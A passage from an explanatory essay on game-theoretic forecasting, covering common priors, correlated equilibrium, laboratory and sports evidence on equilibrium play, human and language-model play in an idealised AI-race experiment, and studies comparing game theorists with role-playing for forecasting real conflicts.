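Suppose the players have different priors and both expect to end up in one of the four cells with a 9. The row player gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the two cells where she wins 9 and 1/6 to each of the two where she loses 9. The column player's probabilities are the reverse. When the row player chooses middle, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the column player will choose centre, so she expects to gain 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. Top would bring her only 2. By the same arithmetic, the column player expects to gain 3, and left would bring him only 2. Both are rational and their rationality is common knowledge, yet each expects to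 win 3 from the other in a game where their gains must add up to zero.

This is a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best according to its own prior. The concept rules out very little. Aumann notes that it often lets both players in a two-person game expect nearly their highest payoff. In chicken, for example, each driver could be almost sure that the other will swerve, and so expect a payoff of nearly 7. Both would then go straight and crash. Tan and Werlang point out that without the common prior, the possible choices are exactly those that survive repeated elimination. Anything correlated equilibrium adds to a forecast beyond repeated elimination therefore depends on the common prior.

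### Should players share a prior?

Aumann acknowledged that the common prior was the only element of his model that didn't follow from the Bayesian approach. His main defence of it compares probabilities with utilities. Utilities express tastes, and it would be silly to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. But people ask experts for probabilities and criticize one another for wishful thinking, which suggests that probabilities aren't purely personal. Aumann concluded that people with different information can reasonably disagree, but that those who have "always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for doing so.

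He also defended the common prior as a research tool. Economists use it to study auctions, insurance, bargaining and much else, because it lets them isolate the effects of information. He thought they had largely ignored models with different priors because the results were too inconclusive for practical use. This is a good reason for a theorist to adopt the assumption, but it doesn't show that two particular labs share a prior.

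Aumann's comparison with tastes is more persuasive, but no two people have always had the same information. The heads of two labs have had different teachers, colleagues and careers. To apply the common prior to them, a forecaster has to imagine what they would have believed before any of these experiences, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

Shared experience tends to bring people's probabilities together. Aumann recalls that Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability Aumann's model uses, liked to point out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. A common prior is therefore more plausible for bidders in a weekly auction than for labs deciding for the first time whether to pause.

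Tan and Werlang considered the common prior a stronger assumption than the others they studied. They thought a correlated equilibrium was more likely when the players had discussed the game and agreed to coordinate through a random device. Two labs could do something similar by agreeing to pause if an outside evaluator reports a particular result. If each lab expects the other to keep the agreement, its best response to that result is to pause.

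Aumann criticized Kadane and Larkey for ignoring how a player's rivals reason about that player and for concluding that Bayesian theory provides no guidance on what players should expect. He was right that mutual rationality can rule out some choices, as it does when only Lab A faces a fine. But his own theorem reaches a stronger conclusion only because it assumes a common prior, which Kadane and Larkey had no reason to accept.

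### A bettor who watches the game

In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990), Nau and McCardle derived correlated equilibrium without assuming a common prior. They hoped to answer some of Kadane and Larkey's complaints about the divide between subjective probability and game theory.

Nau and McCardle started from Bruno de Finetti's argument that people should keep their probabilities consistent because otherwise a bettor could sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. They applied this to a group of players. If a player chooses top over bottom, they reasoned, she should also accept a small bet that pays the difference between what top and bottom would earn her, given what her rival does. An outside observer can make such bets with all the players. If the observer can choose the sizes of the bets so that she never loses money overall and makes money whenever a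 certain outcome occurs, the players should avoid that outcome. An outcome is jointly coherent if the observer can't do this.

In Bernheim's game, the observer can bet one unit on each comparison between a player's chosen option and an alternative, but places no bets on a player who chooses middle or centre. Suppose the players choose top and left. The row player gets 0 and would have got 5 from middle and 7 from bottom, so she pays the observer 5 + 7 = 12. The column player gets 7 and would have got 5 from centre and 0 from right, so the observer pays him 2 + 7 = 9. The observer therefore gains 3. The observer also gains 3 in the other corners, and gains 1 if exactly one player chooses their middle option. The observer breaks even only when the players choose middle and centre, so that is the only jointly coherent outcome, even though all nine are rationalizable.

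Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability. The proof uses a standard result about linear inequalities to show that, for any outcome, either the observer has a set of bets that exploits it, or some probability distribution gives it a positive probability and makes every bet worth accepting on average, but never both. Every bet is worth accepting only if no player told only its own part of the outcome can expect to gain by switching, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Players who can't be exploited as a group therefore act as if they had a common prior.

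It isn't clear, though, why rivals should care about being exploited as a group. When the players choose top and left, the column player makes 9 from the bets and has no reason to give that up to save the row player from losing 12. The argument is most convincing where outsiders can trade with everyone involved, as in the financial markets Nau and McCardle used as a comparison, but two rival governments don't usually accept bets on their own decisions. Nau and McCardle's main result also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, which they called "certainly unrealistic".

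Joint coherence doesn't narrow a forecast of the pause game either. The mixed Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and it gives all four outcomes a positive probability, so all four are jointly coherent.

### What Nash equilibrium requires

Even with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, players may not reach a Nash equilibrium. To be sure of reaching one, they also have to know something about one another's choices or beliefs.

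Two rational players who know each other's choices will reach a Nash equilibrium, even if neither knows that the other is rational. But when players choose at the same time, it is hard to explain how they could know each other's choices.

Knowing each other's beliefs can be enough for two rational players' beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Lab A knows how likely Lab B thinks A is to pause, Lab B knows how likely A thinks B is to pause, and each knows that the other is rational. A will then give a positive probability only to choices that are best for B, given what B believes about A, and the same is true of B's probabilities for A. Each lab's beliefs therefore describe best responses to the other's beliefs, so together they form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

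This argument fails with three players, because two of them can disagree about the third. Tan and Werlang constructed a game in which one player thinks the third will choose left with probability 1/2 and another thinks the probability is 1/3. All three know one another's beliefs and their rationality is common knowledge, but no single mixed strategy for the third player matches both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aumann and Brandenburger showed in 1995 that a Nash equilibrium in beliefs follows if the players also have a common prior and their probabilities for one another's choices are common knowledge.

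Even these conditions may not be enough to predict what the players will do, because the theorem covers only their beliefs, not their choices. In the pause game's mixed equilibrium, both labs are indifferent between pausing and racing, so any of the four outcomes can occur.

Tan and Werlang also formalized Luce and Raiffa's older defence of Nash equilibrium. Suppose a theory predicts exactly one outcome, and it is common knowledge that the players are rational and expect each other to do what the theory predicts. Then the outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would do better by departing from it. Tan and Werlang thought this argument showed a weakness of Nash equilibrium, since it requires the players' choices to be common knowledge before they make them.

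The result also applies to a published forecast that the actors read and believe. If both labs believe a forecast that A will pause and B will race, A will race and B will pause. But a forecast that both will race would come true if they believed it, and so would a forecast that both will pause. A widely believed forecast may therefore turn out to be accurate because the actors believed it.

### Can a player predict its own choice?

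Aumann's common prior assigns probabilities to everyone's choices, including a player's own. Isaac Levi thought that people can't coherently assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. He defended this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* against Wlodek Rabinowicz, who doubted both the view and its importance for game theory.

One argument for the thesis, which Spohn also used, is that the price of a bet can't define someone's subjective probability for a choice she controls. Suppose someone offers the head of Lab A a ticket that pays a million dollars if A pauses. She can make the ticket pay out by pausing, so the price she would accept depends on how much she wants to pause or race and can't measure how likely she thinks a pause is.

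Others reply that the belief can exist even if bets can't measure it. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure beliefs. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own acts. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) treats a decision as a view of the future that a person reaches from reasons for acting, not from evidence about what they are likely to do. In this view, a lab head who has decided to pause expects to pause without having made a forecast.

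Aumann had anticipated a similar worry, that his model seems to dictate the players' choices. He answered that the model describes the view of an "outside observer" who doesn't know what the players will choose, and that the players remain free to choose. Lab A learns about B from the information that led to its own choice, not from noticing the choice itself. It needs a probability for its own act mainly to work out what B believes about A.

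This answer seems adequate for most purposes, because few of the theorems require a player to predict itself. In Tan and Werlang's framework, players' beliefs about their own acts matter only for correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle's result requires at most a player's probabilities for the *others'* choices, given each of its own options. Aumann's theorem does require a prior that covers everyone's acts, but a player could have held that prior before it began to deliberate. Frahm (2016) does not accept Aumann's model, and in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* he calls correlated equilibrium "an artifact rather than a natural consequence of Bayesian rationality".

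Levi's objection doesn't apply to an outside forecaster, because she doesn't make the labs' choices. Bets can therefore measure her probabilities for those choices in the usual way. A lab's chief executive does make such choices, so if he says there is an 80% chance his company will pause, he may be describing his intentions or trying to influence a rival. A forecaster should treat his number as evidence about the lab and not simply adopt it.

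An outsider may still be unable to predict an agent's choice. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the claim that someone with full information about a free agent and her situation can't always predict her choice, even if she doesn't choose at random. A simple example would be an agent who learns of the prediction and does the opposite. A forecaster avoids that case if she keeps her predictions private, but may not if she advises a government or publishes her forecasts.

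## Laboratory games and professional play

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and tells all the players what they are. If the players don't play an equilibrium, an analyst can't easily blame a wrong guess about their payoffs, though players may care about fairness or pride as well as money. Equilibrium should therefore predict behavior better in these games than it does for AI labs or governments, whose payoffs an outsider has to guess.

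### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked each person in groups of 15 to 18 to write down a number from 0 to 100. In four of the ten sessions, the person closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. Each group played four rounds, and after each round everyone saw all the numbers, the average and the winner.

In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses zero. If the highest number chosen were above zero, two-thirds of the average would be lower than that number, so whoever chose it would have a better chance with a smaller one. Zero is also the only number left after a repeated elimination much like the one that leaves the rationalizable choices. So the theory makes a single prediction, and there is no need to choose between equilibria, as there was in the pause game.

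In the first round the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. The target was two-thirds of that average, about 24.5, so a player who followed the theory and guessed 0 would have been further from it than one who guessed 40.

Guesses then fell from round to round, and Nagel's working paper on the game describes the later rounds as approaching an equilibrium or converging to it. Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average and found that the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps throughout. If the last average was 30, for example, two steps means guessing 30 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 13. The data therefore don't support the idea that players learned to reason more deeply. Guesses fell because the average that players started from kept falling. Nagel thought an even simpler rule explained the later rounds better, in which players move their guesses in the direction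 that would have improved their last result.

Equilibrium therefore predicted the first round poorly but was a good forecast of where the group was heading, even though the players didn't reason as the theory assumes.

### Models of limited reasoning

Level-k reasoning is one of several models for predicting first-round choices. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player does the same to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, random choices average 50, so a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which is 33.3 for level 1, 22.2 for level 2 and 14.8 for level 3. Almost half of the first-round choices in these sessions were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or above.

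In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player responds to a mixture of players at all lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = τ^k e^(−τ) / k!, where τ is the average level. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

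Quantal response deals with mistakes. People choose better options more often, but not always, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give the usual formula. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where u is expected utility, the sum covers all the player's options, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. When λ is 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always making the best response.

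In the pause game, suppose λ is 2. If a lab thinks its rival has a 0.6 chance of pausing, racing is better by only 0.2, so the lab still pauses with probability 0.40. If it thinks the chance is only 0.1, pausing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 2.1, so the lab pauses with probability 0.03. In a quantal response equilibrium, each lab responds in this noisy way to the other's true probabilities. With λ at 2, the pause game has just one quantal response equilibrium, in which each lab pauses about 2% of the time.

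The other two models also predict mostly racing. A level-0 lab pauses half the time, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so a level-1 lab races. A level-2 lab races because it expects its rival to race, and the same is true of every higher level. In a cognitive hierarchy with τ at 1.5, only level-0 labs pause, so the forecast probability that a lab pauses is about 11%.

These models give a single forecast for a game with three Nash equilibria, but that forecast depends heavily on the assumption about level 0. If a level-0 lab does what it has publicly promised, and both labs have promised to pause, then level-1 and level-2 labs also pause, and the forecast changes from nearly certain racing to certain pausing. Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out that anyone who uses such a model must first specify how level-0 players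 behave. For a forecaster, this is close to the decision analyst's problem of where to get a starting probability.

### Tests on new games

A flexible model can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the useful tests use games that the model hasn't been fitted to. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten earlier studies, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games, scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different splits.

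In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. To compare Nash equilibrium with the other models, Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance that players choose at random, and fitted its size to the data. Many games also had several equilibria, so they reported both the average score over all of them and the score of whichever one fitted best in hindsight. The average was worse than the score of every behavioural model on eight of the ten studies. Even the equilibrium chosen in hindsight did significantly worse than the best behavioural model on six of the ten.

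The best model was quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with noisy responses. Each idea alone did better in some studies and worse in others, which suggests that the two describe different things about people.

The exceptions, where equilibrium did well, were one study whose subjects were senior finance and accounting students and half the games from a study by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Goeree and Holt had picked those games because people play them much as the theory predicts. When they changed each game slightly, play no longer matched the theory. An analyst who has seen equilibrium work in one game should therefore be careful about assuming that it will work in a similar one.

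Zhu, Peterson and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). They generated 2,416 games with two options per player and collected 93,460 choices, with no feedback between games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on people's choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model of level-1 players with noisy responses and some dislike of risk scored 82%.

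Zhu and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap, raising the score to 97%, by letting the amount of noise and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game. People made noisier choices and took longer in games that were harder to work out. The difficulty affected how well they found their own best response more than how well they judged what the other player would do. This matters for forecasts about labs because a decision on whether to pause a training run is harder to work out than any two-by-two game.

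Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested whether language models could predict people's choices in unfamiliar games. They started with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Each gets what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Manning and Horton instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, and adjusted the mixture of copies until its choices matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices in this game. They then defined a family of 883,320 related games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play them.

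On average, the instructed models assigned 1.38 times as much probability to what people did as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy did. But they assigned only 1.22 times as much as a forecast that treats every option as equally likely, so that forecast would have outscored both theories.

This is partly a penalty for overconfidence. Manning and Horton assumed that players follow the equilibrium 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. In a game with ten options and an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same choice, that choice gets a probability of 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02. Under this scoring method, the forecast must be right about 43% of the time to beat one that gives every option 0.1. An equilibrium could be right 40% of the time, four times as often as chance, and still score worse. Someone who put much less than 80% confidence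 in the equilibrium might have predicted better than with no theory.

The cognitive hierarchy model was also at a disadvantage. Manning and Horton had no data from the new games, so they set τ at 1.5, the value the model's inventors recommended. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated τ from their ten studies at between 0.51 and 0.59. With the lower value, the model puts over half of all players at level 0 and so makes much less confident predictions.

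The instructed models combined a theory of strategic reasoning with whatever GPT-4o had learned about people from its training text. GPT-4o without the instructions did worst of the forecasts mentioned here, so the theory helped. The theory seems to work better as one input to a judgment than as a formula that produces the forecast alone.

### Do people act on their expectations?

Both methods of prediction assume that an actor has beliefs about its rivals and acts on those beliefs. Experimenters can check this by asking people, before they choose, what they expect their rivals to do.

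In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of students play one game 60 times. Each player chose green or red, and one player's gain was the other's loss. In equilibrium, both choose green 40% of the time. Before each round, players wrote down how likely they thought the other was to choose each colour. They earned up to 10 cents per forecast under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. For example, someone who gave red a probability of 0.7 earned 9.1 cents if the other chose red and 5.1 cents if not.

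In Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, players' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs almost 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. When Nyarko and Schotter replaced the stated beliefs with either the opponent's last move or the average of the opponent's past moves, the figure fell to about 55%. But the stated beliefs predicted the opponent's moves no better than the average of past moves did, and slightly worse on the main measure. Asking players what they expect therefore helps predict their own choices, but the average of an opponent's past moves may be a better guide to what the opponent will do.

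People do worse in unfamiliar games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three options per player. In almost half of the games, players did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Random choices would fail about two-thirds of the time, so the beliefs had a modest influence. A statistical test that allowed for noise also rejected the hypothesis that beliefs and choices were consistent.

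People paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated their beliefs than when they chose their own moves, as if they expected the opponent to be more thoughtful than they were. An interviewer who asks a lab's executives about a rival may therefore hear a sophisticated analysis that has little effect on what the lab does.

A forecaster can allow for the chance that an actor won't act on its expectations. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Lab B expects Lab A to race. B's best response is to race if it expects A to race, and to pause otherwise. If B always chooses its best response, the probability that it races is 0.9. If B does so only 75% of the time, like the students, the probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

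### Where equilibrium predicts well

Some of the best evidence for equilibrium comes from professional sport. A penalty kick in football is a version of matching pennies, because the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses and the kicker wants to avoid that. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalties from professional matches. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored. A kicker's natural side is the one he finds easier, which for a right-footed player is his left.

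| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| **Kick to natural side** | 92.9 | 69.9 |

In equilibrium, the goalkeeper must dive so that both kicks are equally likely to score. If he dives to the kicker's weaker side with probability g, then 58.3g + 95.0(1 − g) = 92.9g + 69.9(1 − g), so g is 42.0%. Goalkeepers dived that way 42.3% of the time. By the same calculation, kickers should shoot to their weaker side 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40.0% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found that players didn't follow a pattern from one penalty to the next.

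In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that servers in championship tennis won points about as often when they served to the receiver's left as to the right, as equilibrium requires. But the servers switched sides too often for their choices to be random, so an opponent who remembered the last serve could have gained a small advantage. Amateurs are easier to predict. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews rock-paper-scissors experiments in which people tended to repeat a move that won and change one that lost.

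It is less clear that equilibrium forecast the penalties better than a subjective probability would have. An analyst who had counted past kicks would also have predicted about 40%, without knowing any scoring rates. As in Myerson's auction, equilibrium would have the advantage if the rules changed, for example to let goalkeepers move earlier.

The skill may also be hard to transfer. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish footballers played close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game with the structure of a penalty kick. In 2010 Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley reported that American soccer players and professional card players did not in similar games. If experts lose their advantage when the same problem takes a different form, years of experience in business or diplomacy may not lead someone to play close to equilibrium in an AI race.

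Nagel recalls a market experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which several buyers bid for one seller's item. Any buyer can win by bidding slightly more than the others, so in equilibrium nearly all the gain goes to the seller. Play started far from equilibrium and moved towards it over the rounds, as in the guessing game.

Repetition alone doesn't always bring play to equilibrium. Nagel contrasts these games with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let the money grow. In experiments on both, play stayed far from equilibrium even with practice. This is probably because two players who ignore the equilibrium can both earn more than two who follow it, so players don't learn from experience to stop ignoring it. In the guessing game or a penalty shoot-out, a player who departs from what works loses more often.

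Equilibrium reasoning therefore predicts best when people have played much the same game many times, see the results quickly, and lose by departing from equilibrium. It predicts badly when the game is new or complicated, or when players do better by cooperating than by playing the equilibrium. When two labs first decide whether to pause, their situation is much closer to the second kind.

### People in an AI race

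In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants as rival companies in a simplified AI race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

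Unsafe choices also created a private risk. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had done so half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none. Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people.

Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose unsafe development no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

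The equilibrium prediction was no better. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports what Domingos and Han's evolutionary model implies if players mostly copy whatever earns more. The table compares this with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Average points if both are always safe | Average points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the model | Unsafe choices by people |
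|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model's sudden change between maximum risks of 60% and 90% follows from the payoffs. Suppose a player's rival always chooses unsafe development. The player could do the same, or could start safe and then copy the rival. The copier stays half a step behind, so it never wins the prize and never faces the risk, and it earns 16.6 points on average. Always being unsafe earns more than that (27.2) when the maximum risk is 60%, but less (6.8) when it is 90%. Participants would have had to notice this to behave as the model predicts, and apparently few did. Domingos and Han roughly matched the results by reducing the influence of higher payoffs and adding a lot of random variation. But they chose those settings to fit the same data, so the match is weak evidence for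 the model.

After the registered predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The rival's last move was the most robust predictor in their main analysis. In a version of that analysis without interactions between the variables, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who chose unsafe development in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

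In Domingos and Han's preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the player's own last move predicted choices better than the rival's, which fell just short of significance. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker still. It applied when both players had just been safe, and it was significant in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis. The main models all explained little of the variation in people's choices, so a forecaster who knew the rival's last move would do a bit better than one who knew only the average, but would still often be wrong.

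### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared their first five rounds with people's. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human one, but people and models differ in the variety of their play. Pham and colleagues compared each player's record over the five rounds and found eleven common patterns, which covered about 87% of the records. People showed all eleven, but Claude Opus 5's records all fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's into three, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds the same problem in earlier research, where language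 models often match human averages but become more deterministic as they become more capable. A forecaster who used one model as a stand-in for a foreign government would probably get a far too confident forecast.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. So if an analyst describes a rival as reckless and then asks a model what the rival will do, the prediction may mostly reflect that description.

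Pham and colleagues also doubted whether some models understood the game. In their tests, a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but Pham and colleagues report no such test for them.

### From players to boards and ministries

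Neither AI-race study can show how often a real lab would choose speed over safety. The human participants were strangers playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds. A lab's board has months to decide, knows a lot about its rivals, and has to answer to investors, staff and regulators. Some of these differences could make a board more careful than the participants and others less careful, so 56% isn't even a rough starting probability.

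The payoffs also differ. In the experiment an accident hurts only the winner, whereas a serious accident at a real lab could harm its rivals and the public. That might lead a ministry to step in, a possibility the game leaves out. Because every participant had a rival and the same reasons to outpace them, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition, or whether an agreement between the players would have reduced it.

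The human study suggests the hypothesis that companies respond to a rival's shortcuts by taking shortcuts themselves. This could be tested with the labs' own records, for example by checking whether a lab spends less time on safety testing in the months after a rival releases a model early.

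## Forecasts of real conflicts and negotiations

A forecaster predicting a strike, a takeover or a war has a description of the parties and their dispute, but has to guess the payoff table. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, looked for evidence that game theory predicts well in such cases and found none. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) recalls asking someone who had co-written a popular book on game theory in business, who knew of none either.

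Kesten Green ran the first direct test in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), using six real disputes that had already ended. He wrote or borrowed a short description of each, usually with the names changed. Forecasters read the description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Random guesses from a list of four options would be right 25% of the time.

Three groups made forecasts. The first, mostly students, used their own judgement. The second group were game theorists, recruited through an email to 558 addresses, mostly of Game Theory Society members. Only 21 sent forecasts, and they spent nearly 40 minutes on each dispute. The third group, also mostly students, acted the disputes out. Each person read about one role and then about the dispute, then met the other parties in character and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. Each negotiating group's decision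 counted as its forecast.

Game theorists' forecasts were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judges, 64% for role-players and 27% for chance. But the game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came from one case, about a drug company's board, in which 84% of them were right. The drug's consumers, the other side in that dispute, took no part in the decision. Armstrong found that without this case, game theorists, unaided judges and random guesses were all right about 28% of the time.

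In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped the drug case and added three disputes. In one, Iraq and Syria moved troops to their border in 1975 after Syria began to fill a dam on the Euphrates. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
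|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker proposes selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
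| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-players did best in all eight disputes. If role-players and game theorists were equally accurate, the chance of role-players winning all eight comparisons would be 1 in 256. The size of the advantage is less certain, because eight disputes is a small sample and only seven or eight game theorists forecast each of the new disputes.

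Few people would have guessed this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 30% for unaided novices, 40% for role-playing and 50% for game theorists.

### Was this a fair test of game theory?

Green defined game theory as "what game theorists do when faced with practical forecasting problems", and so tested game theorists' forecasts rather than the equilibrium formula tested in the previous section's experiments. The game theorists may not have used that formula. Five economics students read the game theorists' accounts of how they had reached their forecasts and rated, from 0 to 10, how far each had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts rated 3 or higher were right 42% of the time and the rest 37%, a difference that could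 easily be due to chance.

Of the 90 game theorists who gave a reason for refusing to take part, 72 said they were too busy, six thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems, and four wanted more information. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Gintis thought that people act much as the theory assumes in anonymous markets, but quite differently when they deal with each other directly. This would explain why game theorists did so well on the drug case. Gintis added that ordinary economic models also predict well in the settings where game theory does.

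Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002) suggested in *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models* that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. To meet this objection, Green chose the three later disputes as examples of the kinds of conflict that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast, such as fights over a shared resource or a new competitor. Game theorists were right 39% of the time on these three, compared with 26% on the earlier five, but students using their judgement also improved, from 27% to 33%. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest cases of their own, and none did.

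*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarizes a 2002 comment in which George Wright reports another objection, Gary Bolton's argument that designing a role-play already takes knowledge of game theory. The designer has to decide who the parties are, what each knows and what they can do. But the game theorists received the same role descriptions, so that knowledge can't explain why the students who acted them out did better.

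The scoring may have understated what the game theorists knew. In the football dispute, 88% of them predicted a strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one. The players held a long strike, so most of these forecasts counted as wrong, even though an insurer selling strike cover would have found them useful. Green therefore also scored each set of forecasts by whether it would have led a manager to expect roughly the right decision. On this measure, game theorists got 2 out of a possible 12 points in the 2002 study, and role-players got 10.5.

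More experienced game theorists were no more accurate than beginners, and those who took longer did no better. So a forecaster probably gains little by sending a game theorist a few pages about a dispute and asking for a prediction. A game theorist who spent weeks interviewing the parties and building a model might do better, but neither study tested that. Armstrong's defence of the study warrants some caution, because he had collected much of its data and had promoted role-playing for years. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the critics, Green (2002) invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study themselves.

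### Imagining, acting and remembering

Role-playing might work only because it makes people consider the other side's point of view. If so, a forecaster could do this in her head, without recruiting people to act out the roles. Larrouy and Lecouteux think players form beliefs about each other by imagining each other's point of view in this way. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested the idea on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates to think through each party's role before predicting the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, barely better than the 28% expected from chance. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

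The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. Someone who imagines a negotiation alone has to invent every offer and reply, and tends to invent the ones she already expects. Thomas Schelling, who used such games to study military crises, argued in 1961 that they produce complications that straightforward analysis would not find.

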